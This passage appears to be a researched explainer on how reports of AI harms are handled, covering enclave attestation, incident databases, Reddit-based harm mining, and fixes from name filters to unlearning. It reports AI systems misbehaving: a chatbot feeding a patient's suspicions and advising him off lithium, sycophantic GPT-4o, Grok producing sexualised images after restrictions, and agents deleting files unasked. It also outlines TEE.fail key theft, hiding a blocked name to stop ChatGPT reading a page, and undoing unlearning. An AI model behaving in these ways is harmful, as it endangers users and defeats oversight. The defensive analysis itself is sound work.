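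The memory is encrypted, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can look for patterns. TEE.fail used this to steal the keys that processors use to sign attestation statements, then ran AI programs on Nvidia graphics chips with no protection while the attestation still looked valid. If someone did this to the server handling Owen's report, his phone would receive a correct signature and the fingerprint 7f3a, then send the transcript to a program nobody had approved.

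Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks to be outside what these products protect against.

That position is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers in another country, but less comforting to Owen, because the organisation he wants to keep out may own the server or employ the people who maintain it. The developer could rent servers in a data centre run by a company with no interest in the complaint, but Owen would then have to trust that company's locks and staff. Google says it has hardened the servers for its Private AI Compute service against physical theft of data, but attestation alone can't show Owen whether someone has opened a server's case.

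Researchers are also finding attacks that work by observing a program's behaviour. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, cite two recent examples, SNPeek and TDXray, and expect more. Their solution is to add a layer of cryptography, which Google is introducing for Android's SafetyCore safety features. Phones encrypt their data so that a server can add up the values without decrypting them, and can decrypt only the noisy total. An attacker who broke into the enclave would then see no individual's data.

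This works because Google needs only a sum. A language model has to process Rhys's actual words, so the transcript must exist in readable form somewhere inside the enclave. If the hardware fails, Rhys has no second layer of protection, so Owen should still remove the names and the organ before he uploads anything.

### Problems that better hardware wouldn't solve

Sending illegal material to an enclave is still illegal, so if Ingrid was 17 in the wedding photograph, she should still go to the hotline. Companies also have duties that limit how private they can make such a system. US law requires OpenAI to report possible CSAM, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even when it has promised a customer to retain nothing else.

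Some cases need human judgement. Suppose the chatbot wrote to Rhys, "Some people do well on a lower dose. Have you asked her about it?" That might be sensible advice on the first day, but part of the harm after six weeks of hints that the psychiatrist was poisoning him. A psychiatric nurse who read the previous fortnight's messages could probably tell which it was, while a small model filling in a form might get it wrong without anyone noticing.

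Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a monitoring system for businesses, says that human review of automated alerts is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The customer's own staff can do this review. A harm-reporting system could similarly let Rhys release selected pages to a nurse at a helpline, who would send the developer her conclusion. He would lose some privacy, but only to one person he had chosen.

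An enclave also can't make the developer act. The program might correctly report that the chatbot advised a patient to stop taking lithium, and the developer might never read the report. A log like CORDE's would at least give Owen a dated copy of what the developer received, which he could take to a regulator without handing over the transcript.

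## Publishing reports in incident databases

A developer can ignore a report that nobody else has seen. Publishing it lets journalists, regulators and other families find it, and leaves a record even if the developer never replies. But most incident databases build their entries from news stories, and no journalist has written about Rhys.

### How a harm becomes an entry

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. He took the idea from aviation, where airlines learn from one another's accidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database.

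Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which encourages submissions even from people who aren't sure an event qualifies. In the AIID, a "report" is a document about a harm, such as a news article, and an "incident" is the event itself. The submitter enters the document's web address, title, author, date and full text. If the database already covers the event, an editor adds the document to the existing entry.

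*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors considering a new entry. Is there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was anyone harmed, or nearly harmed? Is the evidence good enough? To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

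The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed. Titles often include "allegedly" or "reportedly" because the editors don't decide whether an accusation is true.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically collects news articles from around the world and uses language models to sort them into events. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database (AIID). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that AIAAIC's editors review public submissions and draw mainly on news and trade media. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects weaknesses in AI systems rather than harmful events.

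Longpre and colleagues compared the reporting forms of these four organisations and of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation:

| Organisation | What the form accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Publishes reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
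| AIAAIC | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Hazards and vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
| MITRE | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | No |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had more than 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026, the numbering on its home page had reached 1828, although the true total may be slightly lower because editors merge duplicates. Growth has sped up. Editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and an earlier roundup. Each incident can have many documents attached, and McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) gives the number of documents in May.

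The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. The monitor is roughly ten times the size of the AIID, partly because software can scan far more news than a few editors can read. The OECD also counts hazards, which could lead to harm but haven't yet.

### Could Rhys's case get in?

A bad chatbot answer doesn't qualify for the AIID by itself. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for further signs of harm, such as someone relying on the answer, repeated harmful exchanges or psychological injury. Rhys acted on the chatbot's advice, so the event itself should qualify.

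The AIID records harms that someone has already documented in public, but Owen's evidence is eleven photographs on his phone. He would have to make the harm public before an editor could add it.

He could describe it in an anonymous post and submit the link. Editors prefer official documents, then independent journalism, then specialist or local sources. They accept a first-hand post on social media if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. An editor would have trouble corroborating a post by an unnamed man about his unnamed brother. A court filing would be much stronger evidence, but a lawsuit would expose Rhys far more than the post would.

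A helpline could be a better option. It could look at the screenshots, get Rhys's permission and publish a short account on its own website without naming him. The AIID already uses such public notices. In November 2026, it added a warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia about an altered video in which a surgeon seemed to endorse a parasite remedy.

The helpline would have to describe one particular case. If it wrote only that forty families had complained about the app, editors would probably file the document as an "issue", their term for a risk or general concern without an identifiable event.

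Editors could record a harm in Colette's case if the employer rejected her because of the false answer. They usually treat a false answer that nobody acts on as a product error. Ingrid's case qualifies more easily because someone has published the picture, but she shouldn't submit the forum link, since the AIID would publish it and lead more people to the picture.

### Keeping names out of the record

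Anonymous submission hides only the person who fills in the form. If Owen writes a blog post under his own name and then submits it anonymously, anyone who opens the entry can still see that he wrote it.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe harmed people as a group first, such as "elderly scam victims". They allow a name only if it makes the record materially better, for example because the person is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly. This leaves a lot to editors' judgement. The titles of entries added between May and July include the names of a man who attempted suicide and a web developer who died by suicide, both after conversations with ChatGPT.

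Leaving a name out of the title may not hide it, because the AIID also keeps the full text of each document, which editors are not supposed to rewrite. A local news story about Ingrid might be hard to find after a few years, but a copy in a well-known database could bring it back to her patients' attention. If the press has already named her, she can still ask the editors to use a description in the title and to choose a source that doesn't name her.

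It could also help Rhys to wait until he has recovered and changed jobs. The AIID accepts old events, and the entries it added between May and July include some from 2020 and 2021. However, other families would then learn about the problem later.

Removing an entry afterwards is less effective because people can download the whole database, and their copies don't change when an editor corrects the website. Dai and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository also adds its own labels to AIID incidents and publishes them in an online spreadsheet. Rhys should therefore see the exact text before anyone publishes it.

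### Sharing incidents without publishing them

MITRE runs a closed alternative, which collects reports of AI incidents and shares anonymised versions with its members. A bank could learn how someone had attacked another bank's AI system without learning which bank it was.

MITRE's form doesn't allow anonymous reports, so an organisation stays anonymous to the other members but not to MITRE. At 53 fields, the form is also the longest in the survey by Longpre and colleagues. A company with security staff could fill it in, but Owen probably couldn't.

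Secrecy makes it easier for a company to admit a failure, but it also prevents journalists and affected people from seeing the record. A member that ignores a known fault therefore faces no public pressure to fix it. The scheme could help a developer that wants to learn from Rhys's case, but it gives Owen no way to persuade an unwilling developer.

### Collecting harms from Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for first-hand accounts that people had already posted on Reddit. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They left out comments because their data included only some of them.

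A Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did most of the work:

1. It picked out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe a harm from AI or serious distress about one.
2. It labelled each post with details such as who was affected and how serious the author seemed to think the harm was, then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
3. It extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems from the summaries and merged them into about 43,000. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
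4. It assigned each post to one or more of these.

To test the first step, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. About 70% of the accepted posts they checked described an AI harm, which suggests that about 170,000 of all 575,000 accepted posts did not. Rowe and colleagues tolerated these errors to avoid missing new kinds of harm, and expected the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts.

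They also report that the model found 97% of the harmful posts in this sample, so it wrongly rejected about one. But in the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered accepted ones by nearly nine to one. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of them, it missed about 100,000 harmful posts and found closer to 80% of the total. One mistake in a sample of 50 is weak evidence, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

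#### What they found

User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of the posts, and much of it was routine complaints about products. False or inaccurate answers accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%. A post could belong to several categories.

About 8,500 posts were about grief over losing an AI companion. These posts increased sharply within days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Complaints about AI agents acting without permission, such as by deleting a user's files, increased steeply in early 2026.

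Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of 24 types of risk, which draws on expert work. Their categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. They also found problems that the MIT list lacked, such as grief over discontinued AI companions. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person who wrote them, and people writing about their own lives are more likely to notice a change in a chatbot's personality than a shift in political power.

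If Owen wrote about Rhys on Reddit, this method could find the case without a journalist or an editor. But nobody would check whether the story was true, or whether Owen had posted it in three forums. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the results provide little evidence about people who don't use it.

#### Whether the authors agreed

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that posting in public isn't the same as consenting to research. They follow the common view among university ethics boards that studies of pseudonymous public posts don't need review if the data contains no identifying information. They paraphrase their examples, and the dataset they prepared for release contains summaries instead of the original posts, so nobody can find an author by searching for the exact words.

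A summary could still mention that Rhys tunes a cathedral organ, which might be enough to identify him. Owen could later delete his post, but he couldn't delete copies of the summary that people had already downloaded. Rhys would have even less control, since he never posted anything.

One of the paper's examples comes from someone who had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts and was terrified that the conversations would leak, even after deleting the chats and the account. The researchers disguised the wording, but this person might still not want the story in a research paper. It would be impractical to ask permission from everyone who wrote the 575,000 posts, but much easier to ask the few people whose health problems appear as examples.

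### Why a count isn't a rate

Duplicate entries can inflate a database's incident count. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add a later lawsuit or news article to the original incident rather than create a new one. Leaving out names to protect privacy makes duplicates harder to spot. If Owen posts an anonymous account of what happened to his brother and a helpline publishes its own, an editor may not realise that both describe the same man. The AIID also allows separate entries for a large scam campaign and for one notable victim of it, so a researcher who adds up the entries may count some harm twice.

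News coverage distorts the totals as well. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented. A chatbot that harms a celebrity will probably get an entry, while one that gives bad advice to hundreds of Spanish speakers may not.

An editor's interests can have a similar effect. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there led to a search for older cases in the local press. The search preserved incidents that foreign journalists had mostly ignored, but it isn't evidence that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm.

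The same batch contains at least six incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis and two involving its competitor Zoox's. To compare the companies' safety, a researcher would also need to know how far their cars had driven. Someone comparing chatbots would need to know how many conversations each had handled.

A rising total of reported incidents can mislead. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. It therefore groups the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares reflect journalists' attention, which may change even if the harms don't. Totals from different databases aren't comparable either, since there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems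 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Reporting to the authorities

Some incidents must be reported to a public authority whether or not they reach the press. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require this only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. McGregor adds that the systems for collecting and analysing such reports at scale don't exist yet. Rhys's case may not be serious enough, and Ingrid's and Colette's seem even less likely to qualify.

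A legal duty to report doesn't necessarily give Owen a way to file a report himself. He should ask the authority whether it accepts reports from the public before sending it anything about Rhys.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a system in which companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others. Members of the public, such as Owen, would have a shorter form that asks mainly what happened, which AI system was involved and what the circumstances were. An independent agency would investigate to find technical details that the person reporting couldn't know. Owen could fill in the form without naming Rhys, although an investigator might later need the name to find the conversation.

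In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as "incident" and "hazard" and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because companies are less likely to resist. That may be realistic, but it would leave all three people waiting because none of their cases is a security incident.

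### Does publication make developers act?

Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AIID and found public responses to 48 of them. Since the editors began recording responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. This figure doesn't measure how often problems were fixed, because a response could be as little as a public acknowledgement from the developer or deployer. A company may also fix a fault without announcing it, or the editors may miss the announcement.

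Knowing who was responsible didn't seem to help much. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for new laws followed sexual deepfakes and other fakes whose makers were unknown. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses than individuals, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. That is discouraging for Owen, who has no organisation behind him unless a helpline takes up his case.

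The study can't separate the effect of the database from that of the press. Almost every entry begins with a news story, so a company that responds may be reacting to the journalist and may never have seen the entry.

Companies also have a reason to stay quiet. McGregor argues that a frank written account of how a product hurt someone could help that person's lawyers in court. He suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the legal risk. This might lead to a safer chatbot, but Owen could not know whether his report had contributed.

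Banks, by contrast, must answer each complaint they receive through the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A similar system for AI would get Owen a reply without requiring him to publish anything, even if no journalist ever heard of Rhys.

A compulsory reply could still be as useless as OpenAI's first replies to Allan Brooks, so an AI complaint system would need to require specific information. It could make the company state whether it had reproduced the behaviour, what it had changed and, if it had changed nothing, why.

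## Turning a report into a blocked output or a retrained model

By now each report has reached someone who believes it and has the authority to act. That person could close an account within the hour or help plan a model for next year. A quick fix can be as good as a slow one. For example, a rule against undressing people in photographs is quick to introduce and would deal with most of Ingrid's complaint about the app.

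| Fix | What the report must contain | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account | The account, or something that leads to it | Hours | The user opens another |
| Refuse a type of request | The request, and the product that accepted it | Hours to days | People reword the request |
| Screen uploads | A hash or a face template | Hours | A hash misses new pictures |
| Filter answers | The name and the false statement | Days to weeks | People who share the name |
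| Return to an older version | The date, and a fault that others can reproduce | About a day | Faults that the older version shares |
| Train the model further | Examples, with what led up to them | Weeks | The model may memorise them |
| Unlearning | The text or claim to forget | Weeks | The knowledge can return |
| Clean the data and retrain | Links or hashes | Months | The model can combine what remains |

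These times are rough estimates for a company that already has the staff and software.

### Refusing accounts and requests

To close an account, the company has to know whose it is. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report from the child-safety charity Thorn, describes how Civitai, a site that hosts image models, can identify users. Civitai puts a job number in the metadata of every picture its servers make and can trace that number to a user. Ingrid's app may do the same, but the forum has probably stripped the metadata from her copy. Even if the app closed her former partner's account, he could open another.

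Refusing a type of request protects people who have never reported anything. A company can do this without changing the model, as long as the model runs on its own servers. xAI was running Grok on its own servers when users of X began asking it to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the resulting posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million, a figure that also included images of men and children. That estimate came from an AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

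xAI's first restriction, on January 9, limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan (2026)). Five days later, X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis or underwear, and PBS reports that this rule covered subscribers too. X also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to DW.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and the Irish Examiner carried the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests, often after being told that the person was vulnerable. In a second round at the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, and xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything between the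 rounds. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled the picture Ingrid is complaining about.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusal was clearly possible. One weakness in xAI's rule was that the separate Grok chatbot still made sexualised images after Grok's public account on X had stopped producing them in large numbers. A report about Grok should say whether the picture came from a public reply, the chatbot or another company's product. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also got sexualised images from Grok after the restrictions.

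Staffing may also have mattered. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit pictures still on the platform.

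Regulators have acted much more slowly than xAI's engineers could have. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was also open when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are more useful than enforcing the rules Europe already had.

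### Screening uploads against a hash list

Developers can use hash lists to check the pictures that users upload and to find listed pictures in training data before they train a model on it. The Internet Watch Foundation offers AI companies its list for both purposes. The list covers more than 2.8 million confirmed images of child sexual abuse, according to its *Generative AI Model Providers*. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, gained access when it joined the foundation in March 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025)).

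Several large developers told Thorn what they do about CSAM:

| Company | Uploads | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hash matching and classifiers | Removes CSAM, but doesn't say how |
| Anthropic | Hash matching and classifiers | Was setting up hash matching |
| Google | Hash matching and machine learning | Hash matching and classifiers |
| Meta | Hash matching in its LlamaAPI product | Filters, except for sources it has reviewed or trusts |
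| Mistral AI | Its own classifiers | Classifiers that remove all nudity |

Anthropic found 859 instances of CSAM in uploads over roughly a year and reported all of them to NCMEC. Google reported more than 600 in 2024. Mistral AI, which had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service, found none. Thorn didn't check these figures, and they don't measure how many pictures the software missed, so a low number could be the result of a poor detector.

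Adults get much less from this system. OpenAI told Thorn that it uses NCMEC's Take It Down programme to remove intimate pictures of children that users upload. Anthropic said it was working on detecting non-consensual intimate images but was still looking for adequate technology.

A list of adult pictures wouldn't help Ingrid much anyway, because her former partner would upload the wedding photograph, which StopNCII doesn't accept.

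### Recognising the person instead of the picture

Likeness matching could catch the wedding photograph. The app would turn each face in an upload into a template, a list of numbers that stays similar when the same person appears in a different pose or light. It would then compare that template with the templates of people who have asked for protection.

Real templates usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison. Suppose Ingrid's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The software multiplies each number by the number in the same position in the other template, then adds the results to get a score. For templates scaled in the usual way, a score of 1 means the two are identical.

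| Face in the upload | Template | Score against Ingrid's | Match at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, in another photograph | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Her cousin | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | No |
| A stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | No |

The same check works on outputs. A fake has to look like Ingrid to hurt her, so its face will usually produce a similar template even if the body, pose and background are new. That is the advantage over PDQ, which would not match the two pictures.

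But someone has to hold Ingrid's template, and she can't change her face if it leaks. EU and UK data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. YouTube, which began offering likeness detection to some creators in October 2025, asks them for an identity document and a short video of their face. A creator may accept that from a company she already works with, but Ingrid would have to give the same things to the maker of an app that undresses women in photos.

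A helpline could hold Ingrid's template for her. The app would send the helpline a template of every face users uploaded, and the helpline would reply whether each one matched. Ingrid's template would stay with people she trusts, but the helpline would receive biometric data about thousands of people who had never contacted it. As with a hash list, the app could also test faces one at a time.

False matches also add up quickly. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, and the list holds 10,000 people, about 1% of uploads will match somebody by accident. The rate would be higher for twins and close relatives of people on the list.

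An app that blocks every request to undress someone doesn't need likeness matching, which makes more sense for a service that allows sexual pictures of consenting adults, or for a video site that can't ban faces.

### Filtering a name

Colette wants the chatbot to stop telling employers that a court convicted her. The simplest filter would block every answer that contains her name.

That is close to what OpenAI did for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had helped expose a bribery scandal, but in 2023 ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had gone to prison for it. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix this. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed to filter them out in time.

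The filter was very blunt. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that "Brian Hood" and the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Such a filter harms everyone who shares the name. A teacher called Brian Hood couldn't have asked ChatGPT to improve his CV, and a colleague couldn't have used it to sort a staff list that included him. Anyone who wanted to keep ChatGPT from reading a web page could hide a blocked name in it. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already had trouble travelling and receiving post because a different list included his name, which a Chechen militant had used as an alias.

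A narrower filter would look for the accusation as well as the name. Suppose Colette's surname is Marsh:

| Answer | Name only | Name and "convicted" | Software that judges the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A court convicted Colette Marsh of theft." | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Colette Marsh stole from a school." | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Colette Marsh testified against a head teacher, whom the court convicted." | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
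| "Colette Marsh won the county chess title." | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

Even if the software judges correctly, as the last column assumes, it would block a true answer about another Colette Marsh who did steal from her employer. To tell the two women apart, the developer would need to store the name of the school and perhaps Colette's town, so making the filter more accurate means storing more information about Colette.

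The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this problem. The first, to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about him.

The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, is closer to Colette's case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it generated a story that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. He had never been accused of anything like it, but the answer included his real home town and the right number of children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false claim might still be inside the model and asked the Norwegian authority to order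 OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

Colette should ask the developer which of these it has done. If web search only hides the false answer, an employer who uses the model with search turned off may still see it.

### Returning to an older version

A developer can withdraw an update that introduced a fault, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

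Dai and colleagues argue that the users' complaints were essential because OpenAI hadn't identified the problem before release. According to OpenAI, its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The complaints ranged from reports that the model did worse at quantitative tasks to conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories. Some people tested which absurd ideas it would praise. Flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so the posts spread. Dai and colleagues point out that a fault that affects a small group of people, or makes a dull screenshot, wouldn't get the same attention.

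Feedback had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Rhys would probably have given a thumbs-up to the message about his psychiatrist, so training on his ratings would have made the chatbot worse.

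For a rollback, Owen's report needs the dates of the conversation and, if possible, the model version. If the advice about lithium began the day after an update, that strongly suggests the update caused it. But developers often let business customers stay on a particular version, so the companion app might keep using the faulty version after the developer had withdrawn it from its own chatbot. Owen would then have to ask the app's maker to switch as well.

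### Cleaning the training data

The best-documented attempt to remove reported material from training data concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published the list for researchers, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image models.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list included links to CSAM. Thiel had searched with PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a method that looks for pictures similar to known ones. Outside organisations then verified many of the new candidates. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, including the pictures, had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

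LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and asked people who had copies to delete or clean them (LAION, 2024). It also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist the day before, although the researchers had known for weeks or months.

LAION couldn't legally open the links to check them, and it didn't have to. In early 2023, it had computed a hash of every picture in the dataset, so that nobody could later swap a picture behind a link unnoticed. It could now compare those hashes with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel:

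| Source of the list | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, and the total without duplicates was 2,236. LAION removed them all and released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, more than eight months after the first report.

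It also had to help people who still had the old dataset, without showing them where the illegal pictures were. Besides the suspected CSAM links, the new version leaves out about 65 million others whose pictures were probably sexual and whose captions looked suspicious. Someone with the old version can delete every link that is missing from the new one. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links is a suspected CSAM match, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links those are.

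LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. That limit is reasonable for exact copies of listed files. But the hashes were cryptographic, so they would not have matched a resized copy of a listed picture or any picture that no organisation had found yet.

One part of the clean-up resembles an ordinary harm report. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that weren't illegal but might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but it removed every link that matched. It could accept weak evidence because removing a harmless picture from a dataset of billions does almost no harm. A developer deciding whether to suppress a statement about a thief has to be more careful.

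#### Why the model can still make a similar picture

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models that have already learned from it. The developer has to train a new one, and even that may not be enough. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that a model can combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content and produce abuse images that were not in its training data.

The fake image of Ingrid also didn't exist when the developer trained the model. The model learned what naked bodies look like from pictures of other people, and her former partner supplied her face by uploading the wedding photograph. Putting the fake's hash on a list will keep that file out of the next training set, but the next model will still be able to generate naked bodies and accept photographs of faces.

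A developer can instead remove either sexual content or pictures of children from the training data. Mistral AI says it filters all nudity out of its training pictures. Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, separates sexual content from pictures of children. It says its software detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy but is less reliable at estimating ages. Removing all nudity also removes medical pictures and classical paintings. If people can download the model, someone can also train it a little more to produce nudity.

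### Training on the report

Rhys's case needs a change to the model, because no filter can cover every way to encourage a frightened man's suspicions. The developer could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Staff would write conversations in which a user grows suspicious of a doctor, add a good reply to each, and train the model to make those replies more likely. They would then test it on conversations that weren't used in training.

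Owen's single passage isn't enough for this. The staff also need to know how the chatbot behaved in the days before it, and they need a doctor's advice. If they simply trained the model never to suggest missing a dose, it might give dangerous advice to someone with signs of lithium poisoning.

Training on Rhys's transcript itself would be the quickest approach, but it is risky because models can memorise text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One contained a person's name, address and phone number, and some passages each appeared in only one training document. Fine-tuning may repeat a small set of examples several times, which makes memorisation more likely. A stranger who typed "You've tuned the organ at" might then get the rest of the sentence.

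Corrections carry a similar risk. Training the model on "No court convicted Colette Marsh of theft" strengthens the connection between her name and theft, and a later version might reproduce that connection without the "no".

Developers can test for memorisation with a canary, a made-up sentence that they plant in the training data. Suppose the sentence is "Rhys's locker code is" followed by one of 1,024 possible codes. After training, the developer ranks all the codes by how likely the model thinks each one is. Carlini and colleagues, in an earlier paper, *The Secret Sharer* (2019), measure the leak as

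exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is 10 bits, the highest possible, and the model has memorised it. If it ranks 512th, the exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would produce.

Training with differential privacy would reduce the risk, but it would also make a rare problem harder to learn. Invented examples are usually better because they can keep the pattern that made the conversation dangerous while changing everything that points to Rhys.

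### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive to do for every complaint, so most methods adjust the existing model instead.

A common approach uses a measure called loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely. If the model gives the word "theft" a 60% chance of following "A court convicted Colette Marsh of", the loss for that word is −ln(0.6), or about 0.5. If the chance falls to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. The developer collects some text for the model to forget and other text for it to keep, then adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

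total = loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

The number λ sets how strongly the model should forget. If λ is too high, the model also gets worse at unrelated tasks, because the loss on the forgotten text can rise without limit.

In Colette's case, it is hard to decide what the model should unlearn, because there may be no document stating that she was convicted. The model may have been trained on accurate reports of the trial, in which her name appears near "theft" and "convicted", and wrongly linked her to the conviction. If the developer makes it unlearn those reports, it may also lose the fact that the head teacher was guilty.

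#### Suppressed knowledge can return

Tests published in 2025 suggest that these methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al.) found that leading unlearning methods could be undone with as few as 16 steps of further training, a tiny fraction of the work needed to train the model.

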